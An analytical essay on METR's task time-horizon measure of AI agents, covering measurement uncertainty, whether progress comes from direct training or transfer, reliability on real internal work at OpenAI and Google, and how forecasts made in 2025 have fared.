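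The intervals for the latest models are so wide because METR needs plenty of failed tasks to fit the curve and locate the point where an agent fails half the time, and Opus 4.6 failed few. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14 and a half hours, to 8 or 20. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on this suite is unreliable, which includes the one for Mythos Preview.

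Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and timing four would cost at least $32,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off to take part.

METR nevertheless enlarged the suite again, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, others are more open-ended, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Lee, assuming a doubling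 every six or seven months, expected models to manage a 40-hour week of work in 2027 and a month in 2028. With a doubling time of 89 days, starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, models would manage a week of work in about four months and a month of work in about ten.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting the people who failed a task as well as those who succeeded raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. One untested possible bias is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the doubling time wrong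 as well.

Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that the measure will make sense for much longer tasks. Five people can't split an hour of debugging, but a month of programming divides fairly well, and nearly every project that takes years consists of smaller ones. If every large project could be fully divided this way, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work could help complete a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But it may work for a surprising amount of software, because agents can keep far better records than people have the patience to keep.

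### Direct training or transfer

METR's tasks are mostly programming and related work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks like these, and laboratories greatly expanded such training while the tasks that models could complete were getting longer. The trend alone therefore doesn't show whether models have become better at pursuing goals in general or developers have trained them on work much like METR's.

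The early part of the trend gives some evidence that training on broad data produces general abilities. The length of the tasks that models could complete grew about a hundredfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. This was before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and before developers relied heavily on RL with code and mathematics, so most of the growth must have come from larger models and broader data. But the tasks only went from seconds to minutes long, and a three-minute task needs hardly any planning.

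Growth then sped up, and the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that it went from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold a year afterwards. The post links the change to spending on RL, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. A laboratory can increase its RL spending tenfold in a year if it starts at 1% of its budget, but not if it already spends a third. METR's November 2026 update found that growth was still exponential for some abilities, which does not rule out a slower exponential rate. If growth does slow as RL spending levels off, that will be good evidence that direct training produced much of the recent growth.

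The same multiple in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian used which AI systems solved each task to estimate how hard it is for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An agent that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones, while going from half an hour to five hours takes much more improvement. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes is near the start of this flat stretch and o1's 40 minutes is just past its end, so the tenfold rise between them probably overstates the improvement. The later rise to several hours was harder to achieve than it looks on the chart.

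METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, although the horizons differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The similar growth rates could come from improvement in a common ability that transfers between fields, or from laboratories adding training data in every field at once.

### Fewer failures, or a slower decline with length

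In METR's formula, a model can improve in two ways. A higher α multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every task length. A lower β makes the odds fall more slowly as tasks get longer, so the improvement is concentrated in long tasks. If planning is a separate skill that models are now acquiring, newer models should have a lower β.

On the earlier suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, twice GPT-5's. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Putting each model's two horizons into the formula gives the following chances of success.

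| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 79% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

On these figures, Opus 4.5 improved only on long tasks and did slightly worse on short ones. That would be an odd way for a newer model to improve, so noise is the likelier explanation. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more at the time, so a few lucky results could change the slope of the whole curve.

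Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each model needs its own β. They fitted the curves to part of METR's data and used them to predict the rest. A version with one β for all 26 systems predicted better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures, and their own improved versions also share a single β. So in METR's data up to spring 2026, progress looks mostly like a general rise in success, with no special gain on long tasks.

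This counts against the view that long-horizon planning is a distinct ability that appears late. It fits better with Ngo's expectation that each tenfold increase in length would be about as hard as the last, though the flat stretch is an exception. Success also declines gradually up to tasks of many hours, which counts against a sharp drop just past the lengths a model has trained on, like the one Men and colleagues found in their crafting worlds. But a sceptic can reply that laboratories have trained on tasks of all these lengths, which would raise the entire curve in the same way. METR also has the fewest tasks at the longest lengths, where a sharp drop would matter most.

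### When nobody can check the answer quickly

METR's work gave early signs that performance on automatically checked tasks overstates what models can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly simple computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

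The November 2026 update therefore includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which is rapid improvement from a low level. Newsroom America, which quotes these grades, also reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, but the grades are the better guide. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

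Developers probably don't train models on evaluation design on a large scale, so the improvement is some evidence of transfer. That evidence is modest because nobody outside the laboratories knows what they trained on, and a couple of judgement tasks can't establish a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to determine.

Research can be hard for agents even when the result is easy to measure. In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve equal improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first use, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1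 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The contest judges every attempt by timing it, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole problem. The agents were cost-effective on small budgets but fell behind people as the budget grew. This may be partly because they started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, which left few easy gains. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

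### Benchmarks and the office

Companies have begun to publish how well agents do on their employees' actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required writing code to run finished models.

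TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives completion rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If practice at checkable programming helped only with programming, we would expect the opposite order. But the order may partly reflect how easily mistakes go unnoticed, since a reader may accept a plausible memo that contains a mistake, whereas a program with a mistake stops working.

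In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses data on agents at OpenAI and Google to argue that the well-known charts of task length are misleading. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The figure for Google is about 9 minutes. Forecasters often estimate a new model's METR horizon from its score on Epoch AI's capability index, and those estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the estimates did from June to October.

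A good part of the gap comes from comparing different workers. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's estimates presumably assume an employee who knows it. Naam accepts that this difference alone may account for a factor of up to ten, which leaves a factor of three or four. Much of that remainder may not reflect poor planning either. Real tasks depend on earlier conversations and unwritten habits, so an agent can fail because it lacks information that planning can't supply. Byrnes and Patel would answer that models are bad at acquiring such information.

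The choice of 80% matters too. OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough fit of METR's formula, if one takes the middle of each band as about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes:

| OpenAI's internal work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 10 min |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% reliability, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, or about one doubling every five months. At 80%, it barely moved. The first row is close to METR's trend, but a reader who saw only the second would conclude that progress on real work has nearly stopped. The second row is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is firmer than this one because it uses more detailed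 data, but any 80% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

The same percentages show that success now declines slightly more slowly as tasks get longer. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, so most of the improvement was common to both, as in METR's data. The difference could be a small sign of better planning, or researchers may have changed which long tasks they gave to agents.

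Low reliability remains a limitation, whatever its cause. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *Against the METR graph*, published in January, Witkin had objected that METR's tasks involve no other people, rarely limit the agent's resources and seldom punish a mistake. Hong's result supports this objection. Witkin also thought METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles.

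An agent can be useful without being reliable. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. A person who checks the work and repairs the failures can benefit a lot from an agent that fails half the time. That person does some of the planning, so a company's productivity is weak evidence of whether its agents can plan.

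### How the predictions of 2025 have fared

The most specific optimistic forecast came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. That August, a forum user pointed out that its fastest curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 finished the year at 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. Mythos Preview reached about four hours in spring 2026, by Naam's reading of METR's chart, so the scenario was a few months early. The gap between the scenario and actual models has since widened. According to Naam, the scenario had agents completing tasks by now that take people months, but an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that Naam cites puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

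The *AI 2027* scenario may have been too cautious about the speed of AI research. METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the scenario in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic had some of the key findings redacted, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI can speed up research considerably without being able to run a long project alone, as one participant in the discussion of Ruthenis's post had suspected.

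Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize expected a sudden jump in adaptability once laboratories trained models in thousands of environments. They gave no date, and METR's record shows no such jump. Redwood Research expected better environments to continue the existing trend, which has been more accurate so far. The optimist who gave even odds that AI could do a really good software engineer's job at a leading AI company by some time in 2028 has more than a year left, but a 25% success rate on code for running models suggests that much remains to be done.

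None of the sceptics' dated predictions gave a figure for METR's horizon, so METR's results are a less direct test of them. Ruthenis's predictions about the pace of change have held up worst. In March 2025 Ruthenis saw almost no progress on long tasks since GPT-3.5, and expected each further round of training to lengthen the horizon only slightly. On METR's tasks, the horizon had by then grown from 30 seconds to an hour, and it rose at least tenfold in the following year. Ruthenis also expected the cost of each extension to climb steeply. That may still prove right, since laboratories don't publish what they spend on RL for each model.

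Ruthenis's claim that RL would not generalise meaningfully beyond easily checked work is harder to judge. The weak results on philosophical arguments and real office work support it. The improvement in designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above", and the high scores for communication and analysis at OpenAI count against it. So far the claim looks too strong, but the performance gap it predicted is real. Ruthenis had said that these predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics. AI has since helped prove famous theorems, which falls short of that but goes well beyond what most people expected in early 2025.

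Patel's and Byrnes's main predictions concern 2030 or later, and METR's tasks wouldn't test them anyway. Each task is self-contained, so an agent never has to spend three months learning how a particular company works. The data from OpenAI and Google comes closer to testing them and gives Patel some support, because agents do much worse where local knowledge matters. But success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, even though no one has shown that models can learn on the job as people do.
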